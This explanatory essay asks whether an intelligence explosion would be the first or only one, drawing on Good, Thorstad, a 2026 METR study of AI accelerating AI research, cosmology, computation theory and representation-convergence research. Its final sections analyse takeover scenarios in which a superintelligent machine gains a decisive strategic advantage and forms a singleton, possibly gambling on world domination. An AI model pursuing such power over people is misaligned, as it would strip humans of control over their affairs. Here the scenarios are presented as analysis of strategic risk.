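# Would an intelligence explosion be the first of its kind, or the only one?

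## What does it mean for an intelligence explosion to have a first mover?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI systems, with each generation advancing faster or further than the last, until they far exceed human ability. The first mover is the first actor in a stated region to go through this process. It could be the first company or state on Earth, or the first civilisation in the galaxy. Nothing in the definition confines the process to Earth, so whether it happens once or many times is a question partly for computer science and partly for astronomy.

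### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, and could design one better than itself. The better machine could do the same, and after enough rounds human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

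Much of this follows from the definition, but it also assumes that each improvement leads to another of similar size. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as capable as the original, which is an explosion. If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), machines can keep improving machines forever without an explosion, because their capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

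Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, expressed the same point as a fraction, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, *I*, and difficulty stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which is exponential growth. If difficulty also falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. With Bostrom's numbers, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the curve implies only that growth becomes extremely fast before something else limits it.

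The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that human affairs as we know them could not continue beyond a certain point. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term from 1983 and tied it to the creation of minds greater than our own, and Good's loop became the usual explanation of how this would happen. Strictly, the explosion is the growth and the singularity is the break in history that follows from it, but people use the terms loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" while denying that there was any single tipping point.

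### Doubts, and the evidence of 2026

Researchers dispute whether such explosions happen at all. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, half of those who answered thought it unlikely or quite unlikely that Good's argument was broadly correct. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the fullest recent case against it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepting that machines may approach human intelligence but disputing the assumption about growth. Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers needed ever more labour and capital to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, and by the end each unit of research produced about an eighteenth of what it had at the start. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process, since speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit makes the algorithm at most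 ten times faster. Energy, money and the size of atoms also limit growth. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather prediction. Thorstad argues that fast growth now is poor evidence of fast growth across many orders of magnitude. One model from 1960, for example, extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people in 2026. None of this makes an explosion impossible, and Thorstad does not claim that it does.

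AI now does a large share of the work of improving AI, and the most detailed outside study of the effect is of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times as fast when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not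 explain it. It also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in research labour. Cotra treats capability as the product of computing power and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the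 two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must speed up tenfold.

The calculation already assumes the diminishing returns that Thorstad stresses, and it implies that AI labour has so far grown fast enough to outweigh them. It is unclear how long this can last. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One year at double speed is good evidence that the feedback loop has started, with people still involved, but much weaker evidence about thousandfold growth, which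 is where Thorstad's objection applies.

### First on Earth, first in our past, first anywhere

If an intelligence explosion happens on Earth, calling it "the first" could mean that no other had happened here, anywhere that could have affected us, or anywhere in the universe. Writers easily confuse these claims, although the evidence for each is quite different.

Nobody has found a trace of an earlier intelligence explosion on Earth, so the open questions here are which laboratory or state has one first and whether others follow. Even then, "first" can be ambiguous, because a speed-up that builds over several years has no natural starting moment. Two laboratories six months apart might each claim priority by choosing a different threshold. This ambiguity hardly matters when comparing civilisations around different stars. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, and two civilisations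 that arose independently would be very unlikely to reach the same stage within a century of each other.

The wider claims depend on the speed of light. No influence travels faster, so an event can have affected us only if light from it has had time to reach us. The events that meet this condition make up our past light cone. Suppose an intelligence explosion took place 3,000 years ago on a planet orbiting a star 1,000 light-years away. Its light passed the Earth 2,000 years ago, so the event is inside our past light cone, and astronomers could in principle see what happened there over the 2,000 years that followed. Now suppose the explosion took place only 400 years ago. Its light will not arrive for another 600 years, and no instrument can detect it until then. An explosion on Earth next year would be the first in our past light cone, even though the distant one happened earlier.

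The farther away a place is, the more of its recent history astronomers can't see. At 1,000 light-years they miss the last thousand years, and in a galaxy 100 million light-years away they miss the last 100 million. A civilisation there could have had an intelligence explosion when dinosaurs lived on Earth, and we still couldn't see it.

Who counts as "first anywhere" can depend on the observer. Under relativity, observers in different states of motion can disagree about which of two events came first if the events are too far apart for light to pass from one to the other. Cosmologists avoid this problem by using a common clock, the time since the Big Bang as measured by someone who drifts along with the general expansion of space. By that clock, whoever is first anywhere is also first in their own past light cone and on their own planet, but the converse does not hold. Winning a race between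 laboratories on Earth does not show whether the winner is first in the galaxy, and astronomers who see no older civilisations learn only about the places and times from which light has reached them.

### First and only

An intelligence explosion could be the first without being the only one. The first mover would be the only one if nobody else would ever have started an intelligence explosion, or if it prevented everyone who would have.

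On Earth, whether the first explosion prevents others depends mostly on its speed. Bostrom expects an explosion to take between minutes and a few years, and argues that at this pace one project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It could then form a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level that can keep rivals from arising. Thorstad replies that if superintelligence emerges more slowly, other projects have longer to compete and people have longer to react. For a laboratory with a six-month lead, an explosion lasting one month would be over before the nearest rival began its own. If it lasted five years, the rival would start when the leader was a tenth of the way through, and a second explosion may well occur.

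The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a first mover near one edge cannot affect the far edge for at least 100,000 years, however capable it becomes. Any civilisation there that is less than 100,000 years behind will have its own intelligence explosion undisturbed. Although 100,000 years is an enormous lead by the standards of human history, it is very short compared with the lifetimes of stars. A first mover might therefore fail to be the only one for a few hundred thousand years and still prevent nearly all the explosions that would have come later.

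### Many explosions, or none before ours

Prevention on that scale requires a way to cross space. The usual proposal is a self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, which travels to another star, builds copies of itself from local material such as asteroids, and sends the copies onward. Its builders only have to make the first one. If the number of probes doubles with each generation, after 37 generations there are more probes than the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, and travel time becomes the main limit. People can't build such a probe today, but systems that far exceed human ability might be able to, in which case an intelligence explosion on one planet could leave traces across a galaxy.

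Nobody has seen any such marks. The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where technological life could have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

Two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about how common intelligence explosions are. According to the argument from universality, there should be many, because one kind of machine can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, so whatever AI can do on Earth it could also do elsewhere. The argument from the silent sky is that an explosion that began early enough and close enough to reach us would have spread into view by now, and we see none, so there have been few or none before ours.

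The two do not strictly contradict each other, because universality concerns what is possible, not how often anyone gets as far as building computers. Even so, it makes the silence harder to explain. If only one star in a million had ever hosted a civilisation capable of an intelligence explosion, the Milky Way alone would have had 100,000 of them, and a single one that sent out probes early enough could have reached us. One explanation is that the true fraction is far smaller because some step between dead matter and visible expansion almost never succeeds, an obstacle the economist Robin Hanson called the Great Filter. In that case, an explosion on Earth could well be the first in our past light cone. The other explanation is that explosions happen but do not lead to anything astronomers would notice, so one on Earth could be one of thousands.

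## Does the universality of computation mean that others could do the same?

The argument from universality starts from a machine that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, but it needs several more assumptions to get to an intelligence explosion on another planet.

### One machine for every program

A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a short list of rules. Suppose that the tape holds three 1s followed by blanks, and that the head starts on the leftmost 1. Here are two programs for it:

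| The head reads | Adding program | Erasing program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave it and move right | Erase it and move right |
| Blank | Write 1 and stop | Stop |

With the adding program, the head passes over the three 1s, writes a 1 in the first blank and stops. The tape now holds four 1s, so the machine has computed 3 + 1. With the erasing program, the machine leaves the tape empty.

Turing saw that engineers don't need to build a separate machine for each job. A machine's rules are text, so they can go on the tape beside the data. A universal machine has fixed rules that make it read a symbol of the data, find the matching line of the stored program, follow that line, and repeat. It adds if the tape holds the adding program, and replacing a few symbols on the tape makes it erase instead. A laptop works on the same principle, except that its memory is finite.

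Universal machines cannot compute everything. Turing proved that no single program can work out whether any given program will ever stop. But adding hardware does not seem to help. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist Deutsch (1985) pointed out that designers soon reach a stage where more hardware no longer enlarges the set of functions a machine can compute, provided that its memory is effectively unlimited.

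### From mathematics to physics

Turing's machine is a mathematical idea, and mathematics alone cannot show that a computer could do what a brain does. Deutsch therefore turned the idea into a claim about nature, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle (the logician Alonzo Church reached conclusions like Turing's in the same year). According to the principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. A simulation is perfect if the computer and the system, when prepared in matching ways, produce outputs with the same statistics. The computer must also work by finite means, so that at each step only a finite part of it moves, the movement depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the movement has a finite description.

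Turing's machine fails this standard in classical physics, because a classical object can be in any of a continuum of states and there are not enough finite tapes to label them all. Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer instead, which he argued could simulate every real finite system, as far as known physics goes. It can compute only the functions of whole numbers that Turing's machine can, but it computes some of them much faster.

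Deutsch regards the principle as a law of physics that could turn out to be false. If a physical theory predicted that a certain device would always determine correctly whether a program ever stops, and that theory survived its tests, that would refute the principle. Even a pocket calculator works only because the laws of physics happen to permit objects whose behavior matches addition. Well-tested theories fit the principle, as they fit conservation of energy, but this support falls short of proof.

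A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle holds, some program could reproduce what a brain does. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch concludes that artificial general intelligence must be possible. He also writes that the field had made no progress whatever in six decades. That judgment looks wrong now, but the argument that artificial general intelligence is possible doesn't depend on it.

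### The argument in four steps

Extended to other civilisations, the argument runs as follows:

1. The laws of physics are the same everywhere.
2. These laws allow universal computers, and such computers are easy to realise.
3. Intelligence is a computation, so a universal computer with the right program would have it.
4. Therefore, whatever AI people can build here, others could build elsewhere, and no builder owns a kind of thinking that is closed to the rest.

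None of the writers who defend parts of this chain states all of it. Astronomers work on the assumption that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, and they test it whenever they find the spectral lines of familiar elements in light from distant galaxies. Turing and Deutsch showed that universal computers are possible. The rules such a computer needs can be very simple. Matthew Cook proved that a row of black and white cells can act as a universal computer when eight fixed rules set each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A working computer also needs reliable memory and a supply of energy, but people built general-purpose electronic computers within about ten years of Turing's paper.

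Deutsch argues that intelligence is a computation and that no kind of thinking is closed to others, but does not ask who else in the universe might build AI. AI improving AI would also be a computation, so if an intelligence explosion can happen on Earth, nothing in the theory of computation prevents one from happening elsewhere.

### Are some thoughts closed to some minds?

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can. He rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might understand things people never could, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes cannot. Deutsch argues that a brain can run any program, so hardware limits a mind only through speed and memory, and technology can add to both. If someone built a computer that thought faster than people, people could use the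 same technology to speed up their own thinking. If a person lacked the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight, an artificial device could compute and send the signals that part would have sent. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons.

Patel doubted that anyone could expand the memory and speed of a brain so easily, and asked whether the fifth or more of American adults who score at the lowest level of a literacy survey could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, the difference lies in culture and in what people want to learn. When Patel brought up the 0.8 correlation between the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families, Deutsch suggested that some factor nobody has controlled for, such as how adults treat the children, might explain it. That is possible,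 but it explains little unless the factor is identified.

Running a program is also different from understanding what it does. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every step of a program that proves a theorem and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Universality guarantees that a person can carry out the steps, but Deutsch needs a further argument to show that they could also understand them.

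The weaker claim is enough for an intelligence explosion, though, because a civilisation that can run the program has the AI, even if its biological members can't follow the AI's thoughts. Two such civilisations would then differ only in speed, memory and starting date, but those differences can decide a race.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, goes much further than Deutsch. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on a distant planet. It sends a probe, the patterns change slightly, it sends another, and soon there is a kind of conversation. Back on Earth, the spacecraft exchanges signals with a mobile-phone tower. Wolfram denies that the second exchange is any more sophisticated than the first. He bases this on his principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behaviour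 is not obviously simple computes at the same level of sophistication. Universality means that some systems can run any program. Wolfram adds that such systems, including the weather, are everywhere, and concludes that we have failed to find alien intelligence only because it is too unlike ours to recognise.

Wolfram's principle is an unproved generalisation from experiments with simple programs. Even if it is true, it gives little reason to think that intelligence explosions are common. An explosion needs something that works towards a purpose, namely designing a better designer, and Wolfram concedes that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to the weather. The principle would support the second step of the argument, because it implies that the universe contains far more natural computers than people had supposed, but someone would still have to program those computers to start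 an explosion.

### Would others arrive at the same ideas?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that aliens would probably think as we do. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) based this on what he called the sparseness principle: when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, they are usually identical.

The evidence came from an experiment in which Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, set out to list all possible Turing machines, starting from the smallest sets of rules, and to see what each one did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, making a string of symbols one longer, over and over, which amounts to repeating the adding program in the table above. Minsky called them A-machines and saw in them the seeds of arithmetic.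 Something that counts in a similar but not identical way would have to be much more complicated, so a mind that tries simple ideas first would find many A-machines before reaching it.

Arithmetic has no close variants. If we remove the number 4, two plus two must equal something else, say 5. But then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and by the time every sum works again, we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 plus 5 equals 3, so we can't use the system for ordinary counting. Minsky's explanation is that a few rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are only a few small sets of rules. We therefore can't expect a slightly different consequence to come from a slightly different set of rules.

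Minsky suspected that the ideas of object, cause and goal are isolated in the same way, but worked out only the case of arithmetic. He called his own arguments "very weak" and allowed that they might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, while beings still worry about survival and control of their surroundings. Another weakness is that the argument depends on Turing's notation, since a different notation would put different machines at the front of the list of small machines. Counting is also a very long way from designing AI. Against people who find minds in storms, as Wolfram later did, Minsky argued that it makes no sense to use the word "intelligence" for something if we can't say how it resembles our own.

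### A test with neural networks

Researchers have now trained many neural networks separately, so they can look for this kind of convergence in far larger systems than Minsky's. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as alike get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

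Part of the apparent convergence was an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks that use longer lists of numbers can look more similar even when they have nothing in common. Deeper networks can also look more similar, because they have more layers to compare and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures, shuffled the captions, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. But when they measured only whether an item had the same nearest neighbours in both networks, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

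So as networks become more capable, they become more similar in which items they represent as close neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the similarity also extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counted how many links two networks shared. After the same kind of correction, more capable models generally shared more links, but the trend faded as the researchers also required the links to match in length.

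This looks like modest support for Minsky, and one proposed explanation is close to his own. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the simplicity-bias hypothesis that the usual training method tends to produce structurally simple representations, which also generalise well. If there are few simple ways to represent something, networks that start out different will often end up with the same one.

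However, models that agree about which things are alike may still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems. It divided each model's layers at the first point where one can predict whether the model's answer will be right. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the models' similarity averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so they processed the questions similarly but produced their answers differently. Untrained networks with random settings were also more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612), which is a bigger problem for the idea that networks converge by learning about the world. These figures need some caution because they come from the measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated.

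In mathematics, the models resembled one another more on problems that most of them solved (0.89, against 0.76 on the hard ones), whereas on science problems and common misconceptions they resembled one another more when most of them failed. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so successful models tend to use the same ones. This is very nearly Minsky's idea, and arithmetic was his own example, but Usama and Chang thought of it after seeing the result and say it needs independent confirmation.

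All of these comparisons are seriously flawed as a test of alien minds, because people designed every network and trained it on human photographs and writing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the data as well as the model, and that there is still no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Two networks that both learned from the internet are more like two pupils of the same school than two species. A better test would be to train networks on worlds that have little in common and see whether they still arrive at the same concepts.

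### The same programs at very different costs

Any universal machine can run the same programs as any other, but it may take far longer. If one machine performs a trillion steps a second and another performs a million, a job that takes the fast machine an hour takes the slow one 114 years. If an intelligence explosion needs 18 months on the fast machine, as in Bostrom's example, it would need 1.5 million years on the slow one. In that time, probes from the civilisation with the fast machine could cross the Milky Way at a tenth of the speed of light, with half a million years to spare. The slower civilisation would presumably try to build better computers long before then, but universality doesn't guarantee that it would succeed.

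Memory can be an even harder limit. An ordinary computer can in principle simulate a quantum computer, so the two compute the same functions. But a general description of just 300 quantum bits takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Many simulations that are possible in principle will therefore never be run.

In *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*, Deutsch argues that the laws of computation cannot explain which hardware can exist, because they are the same for all hardware. Under the theory of computation alone, building a controlled fusion reactor poses no fundamental problem, because it only requires putting some matter into a certain state. Deutsch proposed a broader "constructor theory" to cover what can be built from given amounts of matter and energy. The fourth step of the argument, from "can be built here" to "can be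 built elsewhere", needs such a theory as well as universality. An intelligent species in an ocean under thick ice, without fire or metal, would be subject to the same laws of computation as we are but might never make a computer.

Finding the right program in the first place also takes computation. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much it would take to repeat evolution's search by brute force. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons in all the animals alive at one time, and a simulation that runs through a billion years of evolution in one year. This would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. An engineered search could avoid much of evolution's inefficiency and so need far less computation, but they found no good way to estimate how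 much less.

AI developers have since taken a route that needs much less computation, training networks on text and images that people had already produced. Another civilisation would probably have its own records to train on. Its AI would then depend, as ours does, on evolution having already produced minds that could write things down.

### Who would build it, and why?

A civilisation could have computers and still decide against AI, but Steven Dick, an astronomer and historian of science, thinks few would refuse it for long. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), he proposes an "Intelligence Principle", which holds that the central drive of cultural evolution is to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence, so any society that can increase its intelligence will. A society that refuses risks losing out to competitors.

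Dick combines this with the age of the universe. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old. Dick expects a civilisation to turn from biology to machines within about 1,000 years of inventing computers. If civilisations typically last a billion years, only one in a million would still be biological at any given time, and we would live in what Dick calls a postbiological universe.

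The result is very sensitive to the assumed lifetime. If civilisations last 10,000 years on average, one in ten is still biological. Our own civilisation is the only example, and Dick acknowledges that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution from which to predict what others would do. The forecast for machines extrapolates from trends on Earth and from the predictions of enthusiasts such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. The Intelligence Principle also depends on competition. A planet under a single government could forgo AI indefinitely, because it would have no rival to take advantage. Dick's figure of one in a million is a share of the civilisations that exist, so it does not help establish whether there are any besides ours.

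To know whether others could do the same, we need to know how often evolution produces anything capable of building a computer. The common argument that this cannot be very hard, since blind evolution managed it here, is much weaker than it sounds, as Shulman and Bostrom explain. They compare two hypotheses. In the first, evolution has a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life get there. In the second, getting there takes so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. Under both hypotheses, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution succeeded, because there is nobody to look where it failed. Our existence therefore does not obviously favour either hypothesis, although philosophers disagree about this, and on one way of reasoning it strongly favours the first.

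Other branches of the evolutionary tree are better evidence than our own, because we would not be here to consider the question if our ancestors had not become intelligent, whatever happened to octopuses. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, have a sense of number and can pass the mirror test of self-recognition. Evolution got from simple nervous systems to fairly sophisticated minds several times, so that part of the path to human intelligence probably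 did not require extraordinary luck.

The evidence doesn't show how hard the first and last steps toward human-level intelligence were. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, as far as Shulman and Bostrom could tell. The lucky step might have been the evolution of neurons, or of some obscure feature of that ancestor that made later brains possible. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. No second species has reached human-level intelligence, either. This could mean that the last step is very hard, or only that the first species to get there leaves no room for another. An octopus brain might also work in a way that cannot scale up, just as a chess program can beat any human player without being a step toward general intelligence.

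Shulman and Bostrom have a further reason to doubt that the last stretch was the hard part, based on a model of hard steps. These are transitions so unlikely that the expected wait for one is longer than a planet stays habitable. Given the dates in Earth's history, the model implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our line separated from that of chimpanzees. This is compatible with one very improbable event in the evolution of human intelligence during that time, but not with a long series of them.

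Shulman and Bostrom were writing when human-level AI was still a distant prospect, and they wanted to know what evolution could teach AI researchers. By 2026, it is also possible to reason from the progress of AI research to the chances of other species building AI. Observers were bound to find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, but people would still be here if machines had never learned to write a sentence or prove a theorem. The progress made since the 1940s is therefore evidence, though from a single planet, that a species with computers does not need extraordinary luck to get as far as today's AI. If intelligence explosions are extremely rare, the reason probably lies either in the billions of years before computers or in the still unseen steps between today's AI and an explosion.

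## Would the first intelligence explosion on Earth be the only one there?

Several companies already train AI on similar hardware with similar methods, so if one of them can start an intelligence explosion, others probably can too. The first explosion on Earth would then be the only one if whoever controlled it, or the AI itself, stopped the rest.

### A lead large enough to stop everyone else

A singleton is a single power that can keep rivals from arising. Bostrom (2005) explained in *What is a Singleton?* that it could be a dictator, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and that it could leave people free to run most of their own affairs. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. A decisive lead in AI is one way this could happen.

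Bostrom developed this scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a project needs a fast explosion and a long enough lead when it starts. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A rival that starts its own explosion before the leader's has finished may still lose, because growth accelerates and the rival can be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

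The leader must also want to use its advantage. The United States had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union did, and it did not take over the world. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a quick attack on Soviet cities would have succeeded, but another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. A third thought the risk alone would have deterred the Americans. A government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but a machine that wanted the resources of distant galaxies might accept it. Bostrom likewise thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

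### Many firms, many inventors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated this kind of scenario with Hanson on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. He argued that fairly small changes in brain design separate people from chimpanzees, and that a program that redesigns itself could make many such changes, each of which would help it find the next. He also thought that rival projects with different designs would find it hard to use one another's discoveries.

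Robin Hanson replied that intelligence depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Thousands of firms discover these and sell them, copy them or lose them to competitors, so a project that didn't trade would fall behind those that did. Grace quotes him recalling that in nine years of AI research "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". In Hanson's view, the whole economy would speed up together, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. It would then be hard to say whether Earth had had one explosion with many participants or many at about the same time.

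Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's post, estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would match only $10 trillion of ordinary spending, a modest fraction of world output. Christiano considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. By the same calculation, a laboratory that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump. One reader objected that a project could win with far less than half of the world economy if it took control of the right part, such as the armed forces, or stole what others produced. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal from the rest of the world.

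History supports Hanson's view that others would soon follow. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the parts for it. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery is the normal pattern in science. Many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others working on them gave up when they heard they had been beaten.

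But discoveries that historians call "simultaneous" can be years apart. Newton worked out calculus about ten years before Leibniz, and Darwin had the idea of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace. With gaps that long, an intelligence explosion that lasted a year would be over long before the second discoverer started. Even a tiny lead can be decisive if the winner can shut others out. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the monopoly.

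### What three months are worth

A lead of a given length matters more when projects are progressing faster. If two projects follow the same exponential curve and one is a fixed time behind, the leader's capability is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times the follower's.

In November 2026 METR estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a three-month lag means about a 1.8-fold difference in task length. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would mean an 8-fold difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that once AI does as much research as people do, its total research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued. At 25-fold, it would double about every 2.6 months, a rate between the other two.

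| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Lag needed for a hundredfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 24 months |
| 2.6 months | 2.2 times | 17 months |
| Month | 8 times | 6.6 months |
| Week | about 8,000 times | 6.6 weeks |

A constant lag in time can therefore become a very large gap in capability, even if both projects follow exactly the same path. This happens on a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate keeps rising until capability becomes infinite. A rival three months behind has half the leader's capability when the leader is three months from that point, a quarter when the leader is one month away, and about a ninetieth when the leader is one day away.

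These factors do not translate directly into power, since an AI that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at winning a war or running a company. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post in Grace's series, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might instead be like the gap between a mouse and an elephant, which has a much larger brain but does not rule over mice.

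### Does the lag stay constant?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could win even if AI progress is gradual and widely shared. He assumed that the change would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast. During the past three centuries, a great power with a 30-year lead could probably have conquered the world. Germany in 1939, for instance, would very likely have defeated all the armies of 1910 combined. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

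Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, partly because ideas leaked. Britain banned the export of its new industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a single company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that leaks would not speed up as much as research, because leaks would still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

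Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The original essay had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 36 secret ideas and its rival finds 12 a year, the rival is three years behind. If the rival starts finding 120 a year, the same 36 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months, and it needs 360 to stay three years ahead.

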